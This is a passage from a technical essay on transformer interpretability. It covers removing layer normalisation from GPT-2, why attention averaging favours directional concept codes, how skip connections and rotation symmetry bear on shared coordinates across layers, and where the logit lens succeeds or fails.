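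Heimersheim succeeded by replacing the divisors a few at a time, with some training after each step. The order was the normalisation before the MLPs, then the queries and keys that determine the attention pattern, then the values, and finally the unembedding. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker have unusually large standard deviations, so they kept a separate constant until near the end. After about 500 million tokens of training, the model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, so the increase in loss is small in absolute terms but not trivial.

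*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. It added a training penalty that encourages similar standard deviations in the stream vectors at different positions. The table compares each model without normalisation to the best version with normalisation, on web text similar to the extra training data and on a filtered version of the Pile.

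| GPT-2 size | Web text: with | Web text: without | Pile: with | Pile: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

The loss gaps on the Pile range from 0.025 to 0.096, so the probability of the correct token falls by between 2% and 9% on a geometric average. Longer training did not close these gaps. The filter removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text, such as some control characters. Without it, the largest model's median loss was close to the original's, but extreme overconfidence on a few sequences raised its average loss to 130.

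Overconfidence was a general side effect of removing normalisation. The original models have "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. These neurons work through the final normalisation, and in the medium-sized model without it, replacing their activations with an average did not change the loss. Normalisation therefore has at least one function in these models, helping to set how certain a prediction is.

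Removing normalisation improved one method of reading activations but not another. Direct logit attribution keeps the final normalisation divisor fixed, and for attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 its estimates missed the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's average size. Without normalisation, the error was zero. Attribution patching did not improve at all. It uses a derivative to estimate the effect of replacing the stream vector at some layer with the vector from another prompt, so its errors include the responses of all later layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that these errors probably come from other nonlinearities, which leaves the attention softmax and the MLPs as the main candidates.

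These experiments show that a competent language model can have attention heads whose output is exactly linear in the stream for a fixed attention pattern. They don't show that the original GPT-2 is nearly linear, since it broke when all its divisors were made constant at once. The normalisation of the values, the one that enters the formula for $o_i$, was the hardest to remove. Heimersheim found it more sensitive than the normalisation of queries and keys, and in the later work training failed most often at this stage.

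### From averages to directions

If a head can pass on only weighted averages, that restricts how a model can usefully encode a concept. The argument has four premises.

1. Attention is the only route by which information gets from one position to another.
2. For a given pattern, what arrives is a weighted average of linearly mapped source vectors.
3. When the average includes several sources, a later layer can recover a concept only if its code survives averaging.
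4. A code that reliably survives averaging is additive, so the concept corresponds to a direction.

The conclusion is that training will tend to represent the concepts a model moves between positions as directions. Premise 1 is true by construction, and premise 2 is the formula above. Premise 4 needs a proof. Let $c(x)$ be the strength of a concept in a source vector $x$, and suppose some function $g$ recovers the average strength from the averaged vector, whatever the weights:

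$$g\Big(\sum_j A_j x_j\Big) = \sum_j A_j\,c(x_j).$$

Putting all the weight on one token gives $g(x_j) = c(x_j)$. So $g$ applied to an average always equals the average of $g$, and only functions of the form $w\cdot x + b$ have this property. The concept was therefore already linearly decodable in the source vectors. (Including $W_{OV}$ does not change the result, because a linear function of $W_{OV}x$ is also a linear function of $x$.)

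A small example shows a problem with other codes. Each token's vector has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, each either 0 or 1. Concept D is present when $p = 1$, so it lies along a direction. Concept X is present when exactly one coordinate is 1 (the exclusive-or of $p$ and $q$). A head gives two source tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and $W_{OV}$ leaves vectors unchanged.

| Token 1 | Token 2 | Average | Tokens with D | Tokens with X |
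|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the first coordinate of the average always gives the number of tokens with D, but not which tokens they are. For X, the last two rows have the same average, even though both tokens have X in one row and neither does in the other. No later layer can distinguish these cases, however nonlinear it is. Four of the 16 possible pairs of tokens average to (0.5, 0.5) and are ambiguous in this way. For the other 12, a nonlinear function could still compute how many tokens have X.

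The collision happens for the same reason that linear probes fail on exclusive-or. Since $(1,0) + (0,1) = (0,0) + (1,1)$, any linear score has the same total over the two vectors with X as over the two without it, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

Unequal weights weaken the argument. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the last two rows of the table would give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3), and all 16 pairs would have different averages. A later layer with access to the weights could then recover X, but it would need a different nonlinear function for each set of weights, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. The differences between averages would also shrink quickly with more tokens. Twenty tokens have about a million combinations of values for one coordinate, and their averages all lie between 0 and 1. So averaging makes a nonlinear code fragile but does not rule it out.

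### Evidence from trained models

Some small-scale experiments have found attention working in this way. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied transformers trained on sequences of moves on a grid. A head in the first layer gives about the same weight to every move so far. Its value vectors for the four moves lie in a plane, with opposite moves pointing in opposite directions. Three moves right and one left average to half a step right, so the head's output directly gives the mean displacement. A separate part of the output depends only on the number of moves so far. The same arrangement appeared across the task versions and architectures tested. However, displacement is itself a sum of moves, so this task is well suited to an additive code.

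*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models, which are processes that emit symbols according to a hidden state. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every symbol. The paper restricts the update equations to what attention can compute in parallel, and the restricted equations predict the trained models' attention patterns, embeddings and the vectors that the heads write. This is good evidence that the limits of attention shape a model's internal geometry, but it doesn't show that averaging in particular is why concepts lie along directions.

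*Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) proves a result about language models that looks close to the averaging argument. If a concept shifts every input token along one direction $v$, by different amounts, then after the first attention layer it shifts the last token along one direction too. That direction is $v$, carried by the skip connection, plus $W_V v$ multiplied by a weighted average of the shifts. But the proof assumes that the concept is linear in the input, so it shows that attention preserves a linear code, which is easier than showing that training would produce one.

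### How much of the claim this supports

A head can avoid averaging by attending to only one token. If $A_{ij}$ is 1, the head outputs $W_{OV}x_j$, which preserves any code as long as the matrix keeps the coordinates that code needs. In the example, such a head would pass on both $p$ and $q$, and a later MLP could compute X from them. The head that finds "Sally" comes close to attending to one token. Many heads also spend much of their attention on the first token of the text, regardless of content. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of heads in the original model gave it at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45% after they removed normalisation. This reduces the mixing of content from other tokens, but most of the attention in such a head may still be spread over several of them.

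MLPs offer another way round. An MLP at the source position could compute X before the head reads it, since

$$\text{ReLU}(p+q) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p+q-1)$$

is 1 when exactly one coordinate is 1 and 0 otherwise. Written to a third coordinate, X would survive averaging as well as D does, and an MLP at the destination could turn it back into any other code. The argument therefore applies only to the format a concept has while a head is moving it. A concept that the model computes and uses at one position is under no such pressure, so the argument is compatible with the nonlinear features that researchers have found in some models.

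None of the premises involves skip connections, and the formula for $o_i$ is the same whether the model adds $o_i$ to the stream or replaces the stream with it, so the argument would also hold in a transformer without them. The pressure might even be greater there, because what a position already holds could no longer bypass the heads. It could reach the next layer only through their outputs, mixed with content from other positions unless some head attends to its own position alone.

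Additivity also creates a similar pressure. If a head moves $(0,1)$ to a position that already holds $(1,0)$, the sum is $(1,1)$, the same as if it had moved $(1,1)$ to a position holding $(0,0)$. A nonlinear code can therefore lose information under addition, as it does under averaging, unless the two vectors occupy separate subspaces. But the heads in one attention layer add their outputs together even without a skip connection, so removing the skip connection would not remove this pressure. Linear codes would also keep the advantage they get from the matrix multiplication at the start of every sublayer.

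Averaging thus supports step 5 of the full argument, that concepts take the form of directions, without relying on steps 3 and 4. It doesn't support the claim that coordinates are shared. A concept that leaves its source along $v$ arrives along $W_{OV}v$, and the argument doesn't require these directions to be the same. If $W_{OV}$ swapped the two coordinates in the example, concept D would arrive in the second one. A new probe fitted at the destination would read it perfectly, but the probe from the source would read $q$ and indicate the wrong concept.

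## Why layers would keep the same coordinates

The averaging argument does not explain why a concept would keep the same direction in every layer. In a version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist imagines, each layer rotates the vector, so the concept's direction would change between layers and the logit lens would fail. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why training does not produce such a model. Skip connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, and weight decay encourages gradual changes.

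Weight decay is a training penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$. If ten layers each make a tenth of the change, the total is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. Training should therefore favour models that change the vector a little in each layer.

This arithmetic overstates the case for weight decay, because the size of a sublayer's write depends on the product of its input and output matrices. Dividing both matrices by $\sqrt{2}$ halves the write and the sum of squared weights. Two sublayers that each produce half of a write therefore have the same total penalty as one that produces all of it.

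Nostalgebraist also found that the input seemed to vanish at once in GPT-2, which neither reason predicts. After the first layer, the lens gave a distribution closer to the final prediction, 47 layers later, than to the input token. If the vector changed gradually, early layers should look like the input token and slowly give way to layers that look like the output. An addendum softens this finding. The jump was much smaller when measured by distance from the input, and later layers often ranked the input token in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257. The rare word "plasma" was preserved especially well.

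### The symmetry argument

Without skip connections, we can change the coordinates of a layer's output without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a layer computes $h_\ell = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h_{\ell-1})$. For any rotation $Q$, we can replace $W_{out}$ with $QW_{out}$ in this layer and $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}Q^\top$ in the next. The vector between them becomes $Qh_\ell$, but $W_{in}Q^\top Qh_\ell = W_{in}h_\ell$, so the network's output is unchanged. We can choose a different $Q$ at every boundary between layers.

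The training data therefore cannot determine which coordinates an intermediate layer uses. Weight decay can't either, because rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, a fact that *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses to compress models. The logit lens can read only those equivalent networks whose intermediate coordinates happen to match the unembedding.

With a skip connection, the next layer receives $h + f(h)$. If $h$ is rotated by $Q$, the skip path carries $Qh$, so the sublayer must output $Qf(h)$ for the sum to be $Q(h + f(h))$. The same $Q$ must therefore apply to the embedding, every sublayer and the unembedding.

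A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $Q$ be a 90-degree anticlockwise turn, which takes $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. As in the earlier toy model, "cat" has the unembedding vector $(2, 1)$ and "dog" has $(1, 2)$. The stream holds $(1, 0)$ and a sublayer adds $(2, 1)$, giving $(3, 1)$. The next neuron reads the first coordinate. Without a skip connection, the layer outputs $(3, 1)$ directly. The results below leave out normalisation.

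| Change | Vector | Next neuron's input | Lens: "cat" | Lens: "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| No skip: rotate the output and the next neuron's weights | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Skip: rotate the write and the next neuron's weights | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Skip: rotate everything, including the unembedding | (−1, 3) | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Without a skip connection, the rotation doesn't change what the network computes, but it changes the lens's reading from "cat" to "dog". With a skip connection, rotating only what the layer writes changes the computation, because the skip path still carries the unrotated $(1, 0)$. Rotating everything restores both the computation and the lens's reading.

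A probe fitted separately to each layer can compensate for any of these rotations, so the symmetry argument is about whether layers share coordinates, not whether a concept can be linearly decoded.

In real transformers, layer normalisation complicates rotating the stream because its mean subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) merge that step into the neighbouring matrices and prove that applying the same rotation throughout the stream then leaves the model's output unchanged. Different training runs do seem to produce different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models from a two-layer transformer to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, proposes that models trained from different random starting points compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream.

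SliceGPT also shows that using a different rotation in each layer adds computation to the skip connections. The method shrinks a model by rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation throughout, but found that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned". They switched to a separate rotation $Q_\ell$ for each block, which required an extra matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$, in every skip connection. The other rotations can be merged into existing weights, but these matrices have to be applied whenever the model runs.

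This confirms the algebra, but the misalignment is not evidence that concepts change direction. The rotations follow the directions in which the stream varies most. If a layer writes a lot of new information along a direction in which the stream previously varied little, the directions of greatest variation change even though every existing concept keeps the same direction.

The argument for shared coordinates depends on the skip path leaving the vector unchanged, because addition alone does not fix the coordinates. A layer that computed $Qx + f(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation, would be just as additive, but the logit lens would fail on it. *Orthogonal and Idempotent Transformations for Learning Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that any network with such rotations on its skip paths can be replaced by one with plain skip connections and the same output.

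### A loophole in the argument

A sublayer in an ordinary residual network can still change coordinates if it writes the difference between the new and old vectors. In the example, it would have to add a further $(-1, 1)$ to the stream, which replaces $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. In general, the extra write is $(Q - I)x$, a linear function of the stream.

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a linear sublayer can always absorb the extra term created by changing coordinates between layers. If every layer computes $x + Wx$, one can rotate the stream differently at every layer and choose new matrices $W$ that keep the network's function the same, so skip connections don't fix the coordinates. A nonlinear sublayer generally can't absorb the extra term exactly, so the stream can only be rotated by the same rotation at every layer.

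They tested this on 16-layer networks that classify images of handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the direction its weight matrix reads most strongly and measured the absolute cosine between neighbouring layers' directions. Unrelated directions would give about 0.05.

| Network | Cosine between neighbours | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections and ReLU | 0.959 | 97.6% |
| Skip connections, no activation function | 0.257 | 90.9% |
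| ReLU, no skip connections | 0.360 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 0.041 | 70.6% |

High agreement required both ingredients. The comparison without skip connections is less informative than it looks, because those networks also learned much less. The linear residual network is the more interesting case. When Jeong and colleagues started it from very small weights, the cosine reached 0.99 after one pass through the data and then fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. By then each layer's main direction had turned by 83–90°. Accuracy dropped from 92% to 61% during the collapse and then recovered to 92%, with the layers still misaligned. An additive network can thus lose its common directions in training and do its task as well as before. (They compared weights and did not apply a lens.)

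The optimiser caused this drift. Adam, the standard choice for transformers, rescales the update to each weight separately, so it can move the weights in directions that don't change the loss. Removing that part of every update kept the cosine between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it had previously collapsed. Each condition was trained only once.

Their experiments also showed that skip connections lead neighbouring layers to read similar directions, an effect nostalgebraist does not mention. The identity term in the derivative passes nearly the same error signal to neighbouring layers, so they receive similar updates. Before any training, the main directions of neighbouring layers' gradients already had a cosine of 0.95, while those of the weights had a cosine of 0.04. Without skip connections, the gradients' cosine was at chance level by the end of training.

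These toy layers apply the ReLU to the vector they write, whereas a transformer's MLP has an output matrix after its nonlinearity, so the results may not carry over in detail. The pattern is visible in Llama-3.1-8B, though. The main directions that neighbouring layers read had average cosines of 0.82 for the attention queries, 0.77 for the keys and 0.80 for the MLP's gate. The main directions they wrote had cosines of 0.89 for attention and 0.70 for the MLP. The cosine for the value matrices was only 0.13, but this is hard to interpret because a model can change $W_V$ and compensate in $W_O$ without affecting what the head does. All of these numbers compare only adjacent layers, and only one leading direction out of 4,096.

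A model can also change coordinates between layers without an exact symmetry. An MLP can approximate $(Q - I)x$ with spare neurons, and an attention head that attends to its own position supplies a linear function of the stream directly. With skip connections, however, this change uses some of a sublayer's capacity, so weight decay can discourage it. Weight decay penalizes all rotated copies of a network without skip connections equally, but in a residual network the copies that recode the stream need additional weights. Weight decay is therefore better seen as an addition to the skip-connection explanation than as an alternative to it.

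### What it costs to turn the stream

Geometry gives the size of the extra write. To turn $x$ through an angle $t$ without changing its length, a sublayer has to write a vector of length

$$\lVert Qx - x\rVert = 2\sin(t/2)\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

Turning the stream by 10° without changing its length takes a write 0.17 times as long as the stream. The ratio is 0.52 for 30°, 1.41 for 90°, and 2 for a full reversal. If the stream's length can change, a write of length $r\lVert x\rVert$ with $r$ below 1 turns it by at most $\arcsin(r)$, which is about 11.5° for $r = 0.2$ and 30° for $r = 0.5$.

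Most measured writes are too small to turn the stream much. In Meta's OPT models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found that the cosine between the stream before and after a sublayer was close to 1, except in the first layer, because the stream was much longer than the write. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between neighbouring late layers, or angles of less than about 18°. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the relative size of the writes in Llama 3.1 70B was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* repeated the measurement on Qwen, Phi, Llama and Pythia models and also found the largest relative writes in the first few and the final layers.

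Weight decay also contributes. In a pre-norm model, the norm of the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a later layer needs larger weights to have the same relative effect. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages larger weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and treats the weak influence of deep layers as a flaw to correct.

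However, the stream can be highly similar at neighbouring layers without any learning. *ShortGPT* (2024) derives this for a pre-norm transformer with random weights, where the length of the stream grows roughly with the square root of depth. If each layer added a vector as long as the embedding and perpendicular to the stream, the vectors before and after layer 20 would have a cosine of $\sqrt{20/21}$, or about 0.98. This high cosine shows only that most of the vector passes through each layer unchanged. It can't show that the layers represent concepts in the same way, because a model with random weights has learned no concepts.

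Small writes can also add up to large changes over many layers. Eight sublayers that each write 0.196 times the stream's length could together turn the stream by 90°. Hardt and Ma (2018), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, prove that $n$ steps of a linear residual network can produce any linear map with a positive determinant, including any rotation, with steps that shrink in proportion to $1/n$. *OrthoRank* (2025) observed such an accumulation in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, where neighbouring layers had similar vectors but the last layer's vectors had a low cosine with those from early layers. The low cosine may reflect new information rather than a change of coordinates, since a cosine between whole vectors does not separate the two.

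The limit on turning applies to the stream as a whole, and a single concept may be only a small part of it. If a concept accounts for a tenth of the stream's length, a sublayer can turn it by 90° with a write 0.14 times the length of the stream. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured steering directions separately at each layer of four models with 28–34 layers. The cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and close to chance at eight layers, though the direction for a risk-taking persona kept a cosine of 0.4–0.5 across 14–16 layers. Some of the change may come from how the directions were estimated, but it is far larger than the cosines between whole stream vectors would suggest.

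*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found a similar mismatch. The study trained a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into a small number of active features, on residual stream vectors from all layers. Because vectors from neighbouring layers were similar, the researchers expected most features to be active at many layers, but on individual prompts a large share of the features were active at only one.

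The turning limit also helps explain nostalgebraist's puzzle about the input. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2 and found that the average length of the stream vectors grew by a factor of 10.9 in the first layer. The first layer must therefore write a vector roughly ten times as long as the embedding, and a write that large can turn the stream by any angle. The embedding's cosine with the stream was close to zero at every later layer. The embedding is still one of the terms in the sum, which fits the finding that the input token often keeps a moderately high rank, but the other terms together are much larger. Skip connections make small changes easy, but they don't prevent large ones like the change in GPT-2's first layer.

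### Refining or recoding

If later layers mostly refine a prediction that is already in the stream, they have little reason to change its format. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a theoretical reason to expect refinement. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the final classifier reads the vector $h$. If the writes are small, then

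$$\mathcal{L}(h_N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_q) + \sum_{\ell > q} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

To lower the final loss, training has to make this sum negative, so the writes should tend to point against the gradient. Each layer then acts a little like a step of gradient descent on the vector. The derivation applies the final classifier directly to intermediate vectors, as the logit lens does, so it assumes that the layers already share coordinates to some extent. It also assumes that the writes are small.

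In four image-classifying ResNets, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the cosine between each block's write and the loss gradient was negative on average, and more negative at later blocks. In two of the networks, the first blocks wrote vectors up to twice as long as their input. Removing those blocks destroyed the accuracy, while removing most later blocks had little effect.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens of text. The cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, and nearly always below $-0.0006$, the 5th percentile for random pairs. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is small. No cosine exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so the part of the write along the gradient accounts for at most 0.25% of its squared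 length. The rest may be useful in ways that a single gradient does not capture, including for later tokens, but the test gives no evidence that it is refinement.

Belrose and colleagues also deleted each of the model's 32 layers in turn. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely changed the loss. This tests the thought experiment more directly. If every layer rotated the stream by a large angle, deleting one would leave all later layers reading the wrong coordinates, and the prediction would fail. The result does not rule out small rotations, since later layers might still work if one were missing.

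In Llama 3.1 70B, refinement seems to happen mainly in the second half of the model. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between what each layer added to the residual stream and the stream itself. After an early positive phase, the cosine was mostly negative through the first half, which suggests that those layers were erasing what was already there. It became positive around the middle, and later layers strengthened the existing content. Skipping one of these later layers affected the prediction but had little effect on what subsequent layers added. The logit lens also began to converge on the final output at about the depth where the sign changed.

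In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) found a much stricter form of refinement in ResNets. For each block, they calculated how the vector it adds responds to small changes in the block's input, and in which directions it responds most strongly. After training, different blocks read and wrote along the same few directions, and the vectors for a given image were equally spaced along a straight line. This alignment was absent before training and more pronounced with stronger weight decay. When they removed the skip connections, the alignment between blocks disappeared.

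That last comparison shows a difference in coordinates, but not necessarily in computation. Without skip connections, reordering the units between two layers and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged, so two blocks could perform closely related computations and still appear unaligned. Li and Papyan did not test transformers, and their networks sorted images into a limited number of classes. A language model has to keep much more information than a single class label, so its vectors are unlikely to move along one line.

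In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained nine-layer MLPs on handwritten digits, with and without skip connections, and compared each layer with the final layer on three measures. The first was the cosine between their vectors. The second was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among examples and gives the same score after any rotation. The third was the accuracy of the final classifier when applied to the earlier layer, which is the logit lens applied to these MLPs. With skip connections, all three measures followed the same trend. Without them, CKA could be high while the cosine and the classifier's accuracy were low, because the layers had arranged the examples in similar ways but in coordinates that the final classifier could not use.

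This is what we would expect from the symmetry argument, although the networks were small and the comparison was not repeated across many training runs or matched for what the networks had learned. Even with skip connections, layers share coordinates only to a limited extent. Jiang and colleagues found that vectors from distant layers were almost perpendicular in a vision transformer trained on the large ImageNet dataset.

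The better-known *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measures whether consecutive layers are linearly related, not whether they use the same directions. It tested how well a linear map can predict one layer's stream vectors from those of the layer before, and the score was about 0.99 out of 1 in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other models. The score uses the best linear map of any kind, so the imaginary GPT-2 with a rotation at every layer would score just as high.

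The score is also a weak test of linearity, because the skip connection guarantees a high score when writes are small. If a write were perpendicular to the stream, a tenth of its length, and impossible to predict with any linear map, the score would still be about 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the skip component and predicted only the write, the score fell substantially. They attribute the high original score partly to the small writes. The score also declined gradually during pretraining, so the layers became less linear than they were near the start.

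In one experiment on shared directions, they trained small models with an added penalty on the angle between neighbouring layers' vectors. The penalty raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks from 43.3 to 46.1, and linear probes also worked better. Ordinary training had apparently left the layers less closely aligned than they could have been without harming performance.

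### The axes of the stream

The symmetry argument still allows any single rotation of the whole stream's coordinates. If training chose that rotation at random, no individual coordinate should stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some do. In a 200-million-parameter transformer with a 1,280-dimensional stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached absolute values above 6, far outside the usual range.

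The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which indicates how often a set of numbers includes extreme values. If concepts lay along random directions, a stream vector's coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was much higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they viewed the same vectors in a randomly rotated basis.

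The researchers tested possible causes one by one. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the effect. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on the axes for numerical precision. The most likely remaining cause was the Adam optimiser, because it normalises updates one coordinate at a time. This conclusion is provisional because they did not train a model with a different optimiser.

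In two further models, the stream's axes differed from those the sublayers use. In the first, the same fixed random rotation stood between the stream and every sublayer, and the outliers appeared in the sublayers' coordinates, not in the stream's. In the second, every read and write had its own random rotation. That model trained just as well as a normal one, and its outliers almost disappeared, which suggests that outliers arise when many layers compute in the same basis.

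The second model differs from the rotated GPT-2 of the thought experiment because its rotations sit on the branches, where the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb them, and its skip path remains the identity. What a sublayer writes along one direction of the stream therefore stays along that direction until something else changes it. The model trains well despite its independent rotations, which shows that sublayers don't need common axes for their internal computation, but not that the directions of concepts in the stream can change freely from layer to layer.

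## Where the logit lens works and where it fails

The symmetry argument is a reason to expect shared coordinates in networks with skip connections, but a particular model may not have them. The logit lens is a quick way to check because it needs no training. It worked well on GPT-2 in 2020 but later failed on several other models that also have additive skip connections.

### The measurements on GPT-2

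*interpreting GPT* mainly tested the lens on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The earliest of GPT-2's 48 layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right kind, and then better guesses, such as "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "model with 175", some layers gave "million" as the top guess, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The abstract continues with "billion", so the lens was showing the model's prediction rather than the correct answer.

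Nostalgebraist also used two measures that look beyond the top guess. The first is the rank of the model's final choice in each layer's list of tokens. In most cases the final choice was already close to the top by the middle layers, even if the order of the leading candidates still changed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distribution $p$ and the distribution $q_\ell$ that the lens gives at layer $\ell$:

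$$D(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q_\ell(t)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. It dropped suddenly at the first layer, then fell fairly smoothly through the rest of the network.

That drop reflects the input token's early disappearance. How far the token then fell in the rankings depended on its context. For example, three commas in the same passage had clearly different ranks across the layers.

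The "plasma" example shows why the input token matters. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 two sentences with the phrase "when people say plasma", cutting off the second just before "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers, even though the preceding words were an exact repeat. A late attention head could have copied the word from the first "plasma", where it stayed well preserved, and the lens at the final position would not have shown it until then. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words for such copying, but "G" and "PT", from the first mention of GPT-3 in the other passage, were not preserved in the same way.

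These observations come from a handful of passages and one family of models.

### An earlier result on BERT

*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied much the same idea to BERT seven months before nostalgebraist's post. BERT learns to fill in masked words, so its output step predicts the token at each position rather than the next one. Kao and colleagues gave it complete sentences, decoded every layer with the output step, and counted how often the result matched the input token. In most of the models they tried, decoding the intermediate layers gave the right token more than 80% of the time.

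BERT is a post-norm model, so its stream is not a plain running sum. Its activations are still readable, so layers can share a format without the exact sum in premise 1. But BERT has skip connections, so this doesn't show that layers can share a format without them.

The test is also easier than predicting the next word, because the correct answer is the input token and a model could score well just by leaving it in place. BERT's output step contains a hidden layer, which makes it a more flexible decoder than a single matrix.

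Kao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and normalisation were not enough to explain their result. BERT-large has both, yet its accuracy was far lower than the smaller BERT-base's, especially in the early layers. ALBERT, a variant that applies the same weights at every layer, gave good results. Each of its layers has to work on the output of an identical layer, which is a reason, separate from skip connections, for the format to stay the same throughout. When Kao and colleagues repeated ALBERT-large's layer to make a network 50 layers deep, accuracy was still about 80%.

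### Models that the lens cannot read

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. An extended version did somewhat better by running the model's last layer before decoding, which gives $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + f_N(h_\ell))$, where $f_N$ is that whole layer. Belrose and colleagues found that even this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

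Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the lens. They averaged the probability it gave each token over a large body of text and compared the results with the model's own averages. The two would match if the lens gave an early but unbiased estimate of the prediction. At most layers of GPT-Neo they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which means the lens gave the tokens that the model predicts about 16 to 32 times too little probability on a geometric average. For comparison, the same difference between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that with a bias this large, the lens's successive readings cannot be treated as a belief that changes in response to evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the change.

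The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

All three models have skip connections, so additivity is not sufficient for the logit lens to work. Whether the failures also show that layers use different coordinates is less clear. Written in terms of the stream at layer $\ell$, the model's logits are

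$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{m>\ell} f_m(h_{m-1})\Big),$$

and the logit lens leaves out the sum. As both Belrose and colleagues and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* point out, it in effect assumes that all later contributions are zero. The lens can therefore fail even if every direction keeps its meaning.

The toy vocabulary from earlier shows how the lens can be biased, if we leave out normalisation. "Cat" has the unembedding vector $(2,1)$ and "dog" has $(1,2)$. Suppose the later layers add $(0,3)$ on every input, which raises the logit for "cat" by 3 and the logit for "dog" by 6. An intermediate vector of $(3,2)$ gives logits of 8 and 7, so the lens ranks "cat" first. The final vector $(3,5)$ gives 11 and 13, so the model predicts "dog". On another input, an intermediate vector of $(5,1)$ becomes $(5,4)$, and both the lens and the model give "cat". The lens is biased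 towards "cat" because it leaves out the constant $(0,3)$, and adding that constant would fix it. A learned lens can include both a constant and a change of coordinates, so it can help to tell a missing constant apart from a change of coordinates.

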